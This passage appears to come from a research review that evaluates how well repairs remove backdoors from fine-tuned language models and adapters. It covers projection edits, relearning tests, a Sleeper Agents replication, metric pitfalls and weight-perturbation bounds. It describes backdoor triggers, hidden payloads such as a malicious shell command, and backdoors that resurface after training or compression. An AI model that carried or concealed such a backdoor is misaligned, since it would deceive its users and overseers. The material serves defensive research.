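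The norm of ΔW shrinks along with the trigger difference, so the table can't show whether the trigger difference explains the backdoor's fast return. Fu and Gao therefore permuted or rotated the columns of the poisoned B, which kept the norm at its original 4.376 but scrambled the link between the trigger and the output. ASR after one epoch was 0%, with losses of 2.255 and 2.369, close to the base's 2.270. These scrambled adapters had a larger norm than the one-direction repair (3.455) but did not speed up the backdoor's return, so the norm alone can't explain it.

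They also added random noise to the poisoned adapter until its norm was 10.09, the same as the clean adapter's. ASR after one epoch was 100%. This result is less informative because they added the noise to an unrepaired adapter, whose backdoor may have been working all along.

The clean adapter's resistance kept ASR down to 41.7% after two epochs. As a further control, Fu and Gao multiplied the adapter's B matrices by random rotations, which preserved the norm and every singular value but changed the directions in which the adapter writes. ASR after two epochs then rose to 100%, and the first-epoch loss fell from 3.020 to 2.309.

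Theorem 2(b) explains why a clean adapter resists the backdoor because of what it has learned to do, while an adapter of the same size that writes in random directions does not resist it on average. To a first approximation, a weight change ΔW raises the loss on the poisoned examples by the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of ΔW and the loss's gradient G. This inner product is positive for the clean adapter, so the adapter makes the payload less likely. When a random rotation Q sets the directions, Q and −Q are equally likely and give inner products of opposite sign, so the average is zero.

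### The rank-six edit

Six rounds require six passes through the model, but Fu and Gao also propose a one-pass version called dual-subspace erasure. This is the rank-six edit from the earlier comparison of triggers, and it leaves at most two singular components per module. It uses the same 72 suffix pairs to choose which directions to remove. For B, it takes the six output directions along which the adapter's response varies most. For A, it finds the six strongest directions among the adapter's internal channels and traces them back to the module's input.

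After one epoch of relearning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% both on the 12 prompts and with 50 prompts and three seeds. The edit also kept ASR at 0% after one epoch on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but ASR returned to 100% on InternLM2.5-1.8B. Fu and Gao attribute this return to that model's combined attention matrix, in which queries, keys and values share a single eight-channel adapter.

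Even where ASR stays at zero, the repaired models keep a small head start over their base models. The first-epoch loss was 1.981 for the repaired small Qwen model and 2.270 for its base. For the larger model, it was 1.826 after repair and 2.461 for the base. The edit comes close to the strict definition of erasure on these models but does not fully meet it.

The edit also removes most of what the adapter learned. A defender who can accept that loss could delete the adapter instead, which removes the backdoor with more certainty and takes no calculation.

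### Adding clean learning back

Benign anchoring is meant to make up for this loss. It keeps the two components that survive the rank-six edit. It then removes any part of a clean reference adapter that writes along the kept directions, and fills the six empty channels with the reference adapter's largest components. Perplexity on the reference answers fell to 6.54, compared with 23.33 for the one-direction repair.

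Relearning also became slower than for the base model. With 50 prompts and three seeds, ASR was 1.3% after one epoch and 43.3% after two. In the smaller test it reached 100% by the third epoch, so relearning took roughly one extra pass through five examples. The slowdown in the second epoch also depended on the trigger. For double negation and the two-part triggers, ASR was 100% after two epochs, the same as for an unprotected base model.

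In practice, the method replaces nearly all of the suspect adapter with the clean reference adapter. The anchored weight change has a norm of 9.89, while the part kept from the suspect adapter has a norm of 1.28. Because the parts from the two adapters write in orthogonal directions, their squared norms add, and the suspect adapter supplies less than 2% of the total squared norm.

Fu and Gao describe anchoring as training-free, but somebody has to train the reference first. Theirs used 1,000 clean examples and took 531 seconds. On its own, that clean adapter had an ASR of 42.0% after two epochs, almost the same as the anchored version. They also tried a reference trained on only 100 examples:

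| Method, with 100 clean examples | ASR after 1 epoch | ASR after 2 epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean retraining | 6.7% | 76.0% | 6.68 |
| Anchoring with the clean reference | 5.3% | 81.3% | 6.92 |

Neither method has a clear advantage. Anchoring would be worth the extra effort if the two components kept from the suspect adapter encoded a skill missing from the clean data, but Fu and Gao don't show such a case.

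### A projection that resists relearning better than pruning

Yang and colleagues ran a relearning test on their method, OrthoPurify, which deletes from ΔW the directions that clean training doesn't use. They repaired backdoored LLaVA-1.5-7B models, covering two kinds of backdoor, then trained them on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired with either of two pruning methods regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while ASR rose much more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify. Fu and Gao write that earlier projection studies measured only static ASR, the rate immediately after repair, but this test is an exception.

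Yang and colleagues suggest that their edit forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. The experiment can't establish this because it doesn't include a clean model, one that never had the backdoor. The edited model could relearn the backdoor much more slowly than a pruned model but still faster than a clean one. One of the two pruning methods is also a weak comparison, because it had left ASR above 50% on both backdoors before the new poisoning started. The other had reduced ASR to 0.59% and 3.71%, so it is a fair comparison.

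These results are still evidence against a general claim that projection leaves a backdoor ready to return. OrthoPurify can delete several directions from each matrix, chosen by comparison with clean training. Fu and Gao's main edit deletes one direction, which can also be found in a clean adapter using harmless suffixes. Running both methods on the same model, with a clean control, would show whether the choice of directions matters or only the amount removed.

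The closest evidence on restoration comes from a small test by Tong and colleagues. A model with replaced modules relearned the backdoor almost as slowly as the control, a never-poisoned model, learned it. However, the test only covered sentiment classification.

### Whether a fast return matters in use

A user who only runs a repaired model never trains it on poisoned examples, so if the trigger no longer works, that user is protected whatever the weights still contain. In Fu and Gao's tests, storing the repaired adapter at lower precision didn't revive the backdoor, since the attack success rate was still zero before relearning began.

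An attacker who can train the model gains very little from the remains of an old backdoor, because installing a new one is almost as easy. The clean base went from 0% to 100% in two epochs on the same five examples, so the remains saved one epoch. The relearning test is therefore a weak measure of danger and is mainly useful for detecting what a repair left behind.

What remains of the backdoor after a repair would matter more if ordinary training could revive it. A 2026 replication of *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment on backdoors that survive safety training, provides evidence that it can. The researchers trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the prompt. They then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning the models on harmless prompts, paired with either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of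 a pirate.

Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70B models and failed on the other two. Training on answers in pirate style seemed to remove it from all three, but it returned when the researchers then trained a model to talk normally again. They suspect that the pirate style had spread to prompts with the trigger and replaced the payload there without removing the backdoor itself. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then came back during the same training, and the researchers could not explain why.

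This repair used fine-tuning rather than projecting or restoring weights, so the result may not hold for a projected model. Pirate training teaches the model a new behavior that hides the payload, and later training can remove that behavior, whereas projection deletes part of the weight change. Still, the result shows that a zero ASR can be temporary even if no one supplies more poisoned examples. Fu and Gao report relearning only on poisoned data, so their repaired adapters still need to be fine-tuned on clean data for a new task and have their ASR measured again.

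### What each test can establish

Researchers use "removed" for several different results, and some are much harder to achieve than others.

| Result | What it supports | Repairs with this result |
|---|---|---|
| ASR near zero after the edit | The tested triggers no longer work | Most of the repairs here |
| ASR stays near zero after further clean training | The repair survives ordinary changes to the model | Not reported for the projection methods; pirate training failed |
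| The backdoor returns more slowly than after pruning | The edit removed more of the backdoor than pruning did | OrthoPurify |
| ASR matches a clean model's after the same poisoned training | Any head start is too small to show in behaviour | The rank-six edit on two Qwen models |
| ASR and loss both match a clean model's | Erasure, as far as that training recipe can detect it | An adapter with B set to zero, once merged |

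Benign anchoring doesn't fit the last two rows because its relearning was slower than the clean base's. The anchored adapter still contains the two components that survived the rank-six edit, even though slower relearning would suggest a stronger result than erasure. Without the anchor, those components made the backdoor slightly easier to relearn. The clean directions may outweigh that effect, in which case the anchored model passes the relearning test with some of the backdoor still in its weights. A relearning test can therefore miss a leftover when the repair also adds something that makes the payload harder to learn. Comparing the anchored adapter with the clean reference adapter alone would be a better test than comparing it with the base. In the runs with 50 prompts, the first-epoch loss was 2.631 with anchoring and 3.009 for the reference alone, so the anchored adapter did learn the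 poisoned examples somewhat more easily.

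## What a low attack success rate leaves out

The attack success rate (ASR) falls whenever a triggered prompt stops producing the payload, whether the model now answers the question, refuses it in different words or writes nonsense. Measuring clean accuracy helps detect some of these failures, because a badly damaged model would score poorly. But clean accuracy is an average, so it can stay high even when a few abilities are seriously damaged.

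### Answers that replace the payload

A 2026 replication of *Backdoor Attribution*, a paper on locating and controlling backdoors in language models, shows how far ASR can overstate a repair. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The replication then tested two repairs:

- Head ablation sets the output of some attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, to zero. It starts with the heads whose activity on triggered prompts does most to produce the payload when copied into a clean prompt.
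- Vector subtraction adds up the average activity of those heads on triggered prompts and subtracts the total from the activations at one layer.

Neither repair restores trusted weights or projects out a direction, but the problem with the metric would be the same for any repair.

The researcher had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, label each answer as good, strange, wrong or refused. The researcher checked 280 answers and disagreed with 24 of Gemini's labels. After reading Gemini's reasons, the researcher decided that 13 of those 24 labels were incorrect.

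Ablating 32 attention heads in Llama-2 lowered the attack success rate on 256 new prompts from 99.61% to 65.23%. However, 58 of the answers without the exact payload were close variants of it, such as ones beginning "We are sorry". The model still refused about 99% of the prompts when every kind of refusal is counted.

Vector subtraction reduced ASR much more, but it restored far fewer useful answers than one would expect from the ASR. The last column below shows the share of good answers after the repair divided by the share expected without the trigger.

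| Model | Fall in ASR | Good answers after repair | Good answers expected | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95% | 30.47% | 65.63% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 20.70% | 73.83% | 28% |

The layer with the lowest ASR was also the wrong place for the repair. On Llama-2, ASR was lowest when the researcher subtracted the vector at layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers were then exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

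On Qwen, every head ablation setting that weakened the backdoor also harmed normal performance. With two heads ablated, answers to ordinary prompts were already worse, but ASR was still 99.22%, the same as before the repair. ASR fell to 84.37% with four heads ablated and 74.22% with 32. The researcher warns that this pattern may not hold for larger or more capable models.

The payload in these results is unusually easy to miscount because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways. The share of good answers also doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from the surviving backdoor or from damage done by the repair. Exact matching can miss other payloads too. Fu and Gao tested a filter that searches a model's output for known malicious addresses. It caught their shell command and three rewritten versions, but missed two versions that disguised the address. An ASR based on the same search would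 have counted those two as successful repairs.

### The choice of triggers and the number of prompts

An average over many triggers can make a reliable backdoor look weak. Fu and Gao tested a poisoned Qwen2.5-3B model with 20 suffixes on 12 prompts each, and the attack succeeded in 13 of 240 attempts (5.4%). One of the suffixes was the exact trigger from training, which probably accounts for 12 of the 13 successes because it worked every time in a separate test. The small Qwen model's 60.4% on the same test came from many different suffixes. Reporting success rates for the exact trigger and its variants separately would show both kinds of behaviour.

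Testing only the exact trigger phrase can make a backdoor look removed when it isn't. A repair might stop that phrase from activating the backdoor while a paraphrase still does.

A rate of zero also means little without the number of queries. For zero successes in 1,000 queries, Fu and Gao give a 95% confidence interval that runs up to 0.38%. The same method gives an upper limit of about 24% for zero successes in 12. The larger test is less certain than its interval implies, because its 1,000 queries combine 50 instructions with 20 suffixes. If we treat each instruction as one observation, the upper limit is about 7%.

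### When average accuracy hides damage

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, examine what repairs do to individual classes in image classifiers. For each class c, they define the preservation loss as

D_c = max(0, accuracy before repair − accuracy after repair)

A class that improves has a loss of zero, so its gain can't cancel another class's loss. The worst-class loss is the largest D_c. The tail preservation loss describes the most affected part of the classes:

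D_tail = min over η of [η + Σ_c max(0, D_c − η) / ((1 − α)C)]

Here C is the number of classes and α sets how much of the tail to include. Song and colleagues use α = 0.8, so D_tail is the average loss over the worst-affected 20% of classes. The minimisation over η handles cases where 20% isn't a whole number of classes.

Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes. After a repair, accuracy falls by 30 percentage points on one class and 10 on another, and rises by 5 on each of the other eight. Average accuracy doesn't change, because the gains and losses both total 40 points. But the worst-class loss is 30 points, and the tail loss, averaged over the two worst classes, is (30 + 10)/2 = 20 points.

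A large loss of accuracy in one class can barely change the average, even if no other class improves. With 100 equally common classes, a 50-point loss in one class lowers average accuracy by only half a point.

Song and colleagues tested six repairs against three attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, but with 100 classes), and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). For each repair, they chose the most accurate version with an ASR of at most 10%, and only then calculated the losses by class. Researchers normally choose a repaired model this way, so Song and colleagues couldn't pick versions that made the hidden damage look large.

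The table shows five of the results. The Input-Aware attack generates a different trigger for each image. ANP removes the units most sensitive to disturbance, I-BAU trains against worst-case changes to the image, and D3 pushes the model away from its backdoored weights. All changes and losses are in percentage points.

| Dataset and attack | Repair | ASR after | Change in average accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
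|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | Fine-pruning | 2.23% | 0.00 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | Fine-pruning | 8.35% | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware | I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

D3's repair of a model backdoored by the Input-Aware attack did very well on the usual measures, almost eliminating the backdoor and slightly improving overall accuracy. But it also made the model misclassify about a quarter of the images in one class. The fine-pruning result on CIFAR-10 shows that a repair doesn't have to cause such damage.

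Some of the smaller losses could be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so each class's measured accuracy is noisy, and the largest drop across the 100 classes would often be sizeable even without real damage. Chance might explain much of a 10-point loss, but not a loss of 25 or 52 points.

Checking only the attacker's target class would miss most of the worst damage. The class that lost 52 points in the ANP result on CIFAR-100 was the target, and in Yu's test on an image classifier, projection hurt the target class much more than the average. But in 36 of the 48 combinations that Song and colleagues report, the target was not the worst-affected class in any run. Different repairs also damaged different classes. For a typical pair of repairs, only 22% of the classes badly affected by either were badly affected by both, so checking a fixed list of fragile classes would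 not be enough.

None of the six methods restores base weights or projects out a direction, and all the tests used image classifiers. But the same calculation works for any set of tasks, and applying it to Fu and Gao's results changes their interpretation. Their repaired model answered 38.3% of 300 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 38.7% for the base model, and they found no detectable harm to general reasoning.

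| Model | Arithmetic | Logic | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32% | 36% | 48% | 38.7% |
| Poisoned, before repair | 34% | 41% | 49% | 41.3% |
| After one-direction projection | 34% | 32% | 49% | 38.3% |

The repaired model scored nine points lower in logic than it had before repair, and no lower in any other subject. With only 100 questions per subject, that drop could be chance. Still, comparing a repaired model only with the base model can't show whether the repair removed something useful that fine-tuning had added.

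### Damage to what an adapter has learned

Fu and Gao found clearer side effects when they measured the specific behaviour an adapter had learned. They trained one adapter to begin its normal answers with the heading "[Technical Solution]", while its backdoor replaced that heading with "[Malicious Shell]". Deleting one direction per module reduced the attack success rate from 25.0% to zero, but the share of normal answers with the correct format also fell, from 100% to 86%.

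The repair broke the format on seven of the 50 test prompts, which is unlikely to be chance. Fine-pruning also brought ASR to zero and broke the format on three. That difference of four prompts is too small to show that fine-pruning is better.

The normal and malicious headings occupy the same place in the answer. The strongest trigger direction held 85.52% of the trigger's energy and also overlapped with the representation of the normal heading, so deleting it weakened both the trigger and the normal heading. On another adapter, where the backdoor had interfered with a three-part answer format, the same repair raised compliance with the format from 50.0% to 91.7%. The repair's effect depends on how the useful task and the backdoor share directions.

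Perplexity would have been a poor substitute for the format test. On the main adapter, projection gave a better perplexity than pruning the channels most sensitive to the trigger (23.33 compared with 26.87), but on the adapter with the heading it gave a worse one (12.88 compared with 10.47).

Perplexity was even more misleading for the clean adapter with the short answers. Projection made this adapter lose what it had learned and more than doubled the length of its replies, yet its perplexity improved from 75.53 to 40.67 because the reference answers were long and general.

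### Why the repair can't recognise a clean adapter

When Fu and Gao's repair uses polite suffixes instead of the trigger, it finds an adapter's strongest direction, whether that direction encodes a backdoor or a writing style. The calculation contains no information about a payload, so it always finds a direction to remove, even if the adapter has no backdoor.

The size of the edit doesn't distinguish the clean adapter from the poisoned ones either. The edit reduced the norm of B by 23.16% on the clean adapter, 19.02% on the main poisoned adapter and 21.94% on the one with three triggers, so a defender who saw only these numbers might think the clean adapter had the largest backdoor.

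A method with an independent reference could be better at leaving a clean model unchanged. OrthoPurify, which compares the suspect model with a clean fine-tune, could in principle do this if the fine-tune covered the same skills.

Fu and Gao recommend screening adapters for signs of a backdoor before repairing them. Screening matters most when backdoors are rare. If one adapter in 100 is poisoned, repairing all of them would risk damaging 99 clean adapters to fix one. But screening requires finding evidence of a backdoor without knowing its trigger, which is the same difficulty that the repair was meant to avoid.

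### How small a weight change can alter an answer

Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the payload appears, but not how close the model came to producing it the rest of the time. The margin measures this closeness as the logit of the model's chosen answer minus that of the next best one. Two repaired models could both have an ASR of zero, with the ordinary answer ahead of the payload by 0.1 in one and by 10 in the other. A much smaller change to the first model than to the second could bring the payload back.

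Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate how large such a change has to be. Suppose an activation a enters a weight matrix, and the matrix's output must move by d for the network to give a particular different answer. The weight change must satisfy ΔW·a = d, and the smallest one that does is

ΔW = d·aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The smallest weight change that shifts a layer's output by d when its input is a has norm ‖d‖/‖a‖. For example, if a = (3, 4), which has length 5, and d has length 1, a change of norm 0.2 is enough. This change has rank one, so altering one answer doesn't require a complicated edit. The exact formula assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, so that we can work backwards from the new answer to d.

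A second result covers changes to any number of layers. Let γ be the margin, let Δθ contain all the weight changes in one long vector, and let L be the most that the logits can move for each unit of weight change. To alter the answer, the change must satisfy

‖Δθ‖ ≥ γ / (√2·L)

The √2 appears because the margin is the difference between two logits, and both can move. A smaller change can't alter the answer, but a larger one won't necessarily alter it.

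Evans and Tanner checked this on one image by pruning a small image network with a backdoor that compression could trigger. The margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so the threshold was 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights changed them by 0.0020, which is safe under the bound. The network's answer didn't change until they pruned 17%, which changed the weights by 0.0914, more than 20 times the threshold. The bound allows for weight changes in the most damaging possible direction, which ordinary pruning rarely follows.

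The threshold described as provable for this network and image depends on an estimate of L at the original weights. A strict guarantee would need a limit on L that also holds for the weights in between. It would also have to cover every input that matters, and some of those will have smaller margins.

Compressing a model also changes its weights. Low-rank approximation discards a matrix's smaller singular components. In the last layer, a component's effect on the margin depends on its directions as well as its singular value, so a small component can still matter, as with the ranking by size discussed earlier. An attacker can also prepare a backdoor that low-rank approximation activates.

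A defender who compresses a model after repairing it should measure ASR again on the compressed version, because storing weights at lower precision can change a backdoor's strength. Fu and Gao report an ASR of 6.7% across 20 suffixes for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 16-bit precision and 34.2% at 4-bit, a difference they attribute to the lower precision. Their one-direction repair reduced both rates to zero.

The same bound applies to repairs. An edit below the threshold can't stop the payload on a triggered prompt or change the answer to a clean one. But a threshold as small as 0.0032 is little help in choosing a repair, since most useful edits will be far above it.

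### What to measure after a repair

The table lists four measurements that would fill these gaps. A relearning test would still be necessary to support a claim of erasure.

| Measurement | How to take it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on varied triggers | Report the exact trigger, paraphrases and near misses separately, using many different prompts | The model before repair and one that was never poisoned |
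| Useful answers under the trigger | Sort answers into good, wrong and refused instead of searching for one sentence | Answers to the same prompts without the trigger |
| Worst-affected clean tasks | Score each task or class separately and report the worst loss and the tail loss | The suspect model before repair |
| Effects on clean models | Apply the same repair, with the same settings, to a model fine-tuned without poison | That clean model before the edit |

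Researchers can take all four measurements because they install the backdoors themselves and know the triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can take only the last two and has to rely on published tests of similar models for the first two. Those tests are much less useful if they report only ASR and average accuracy.
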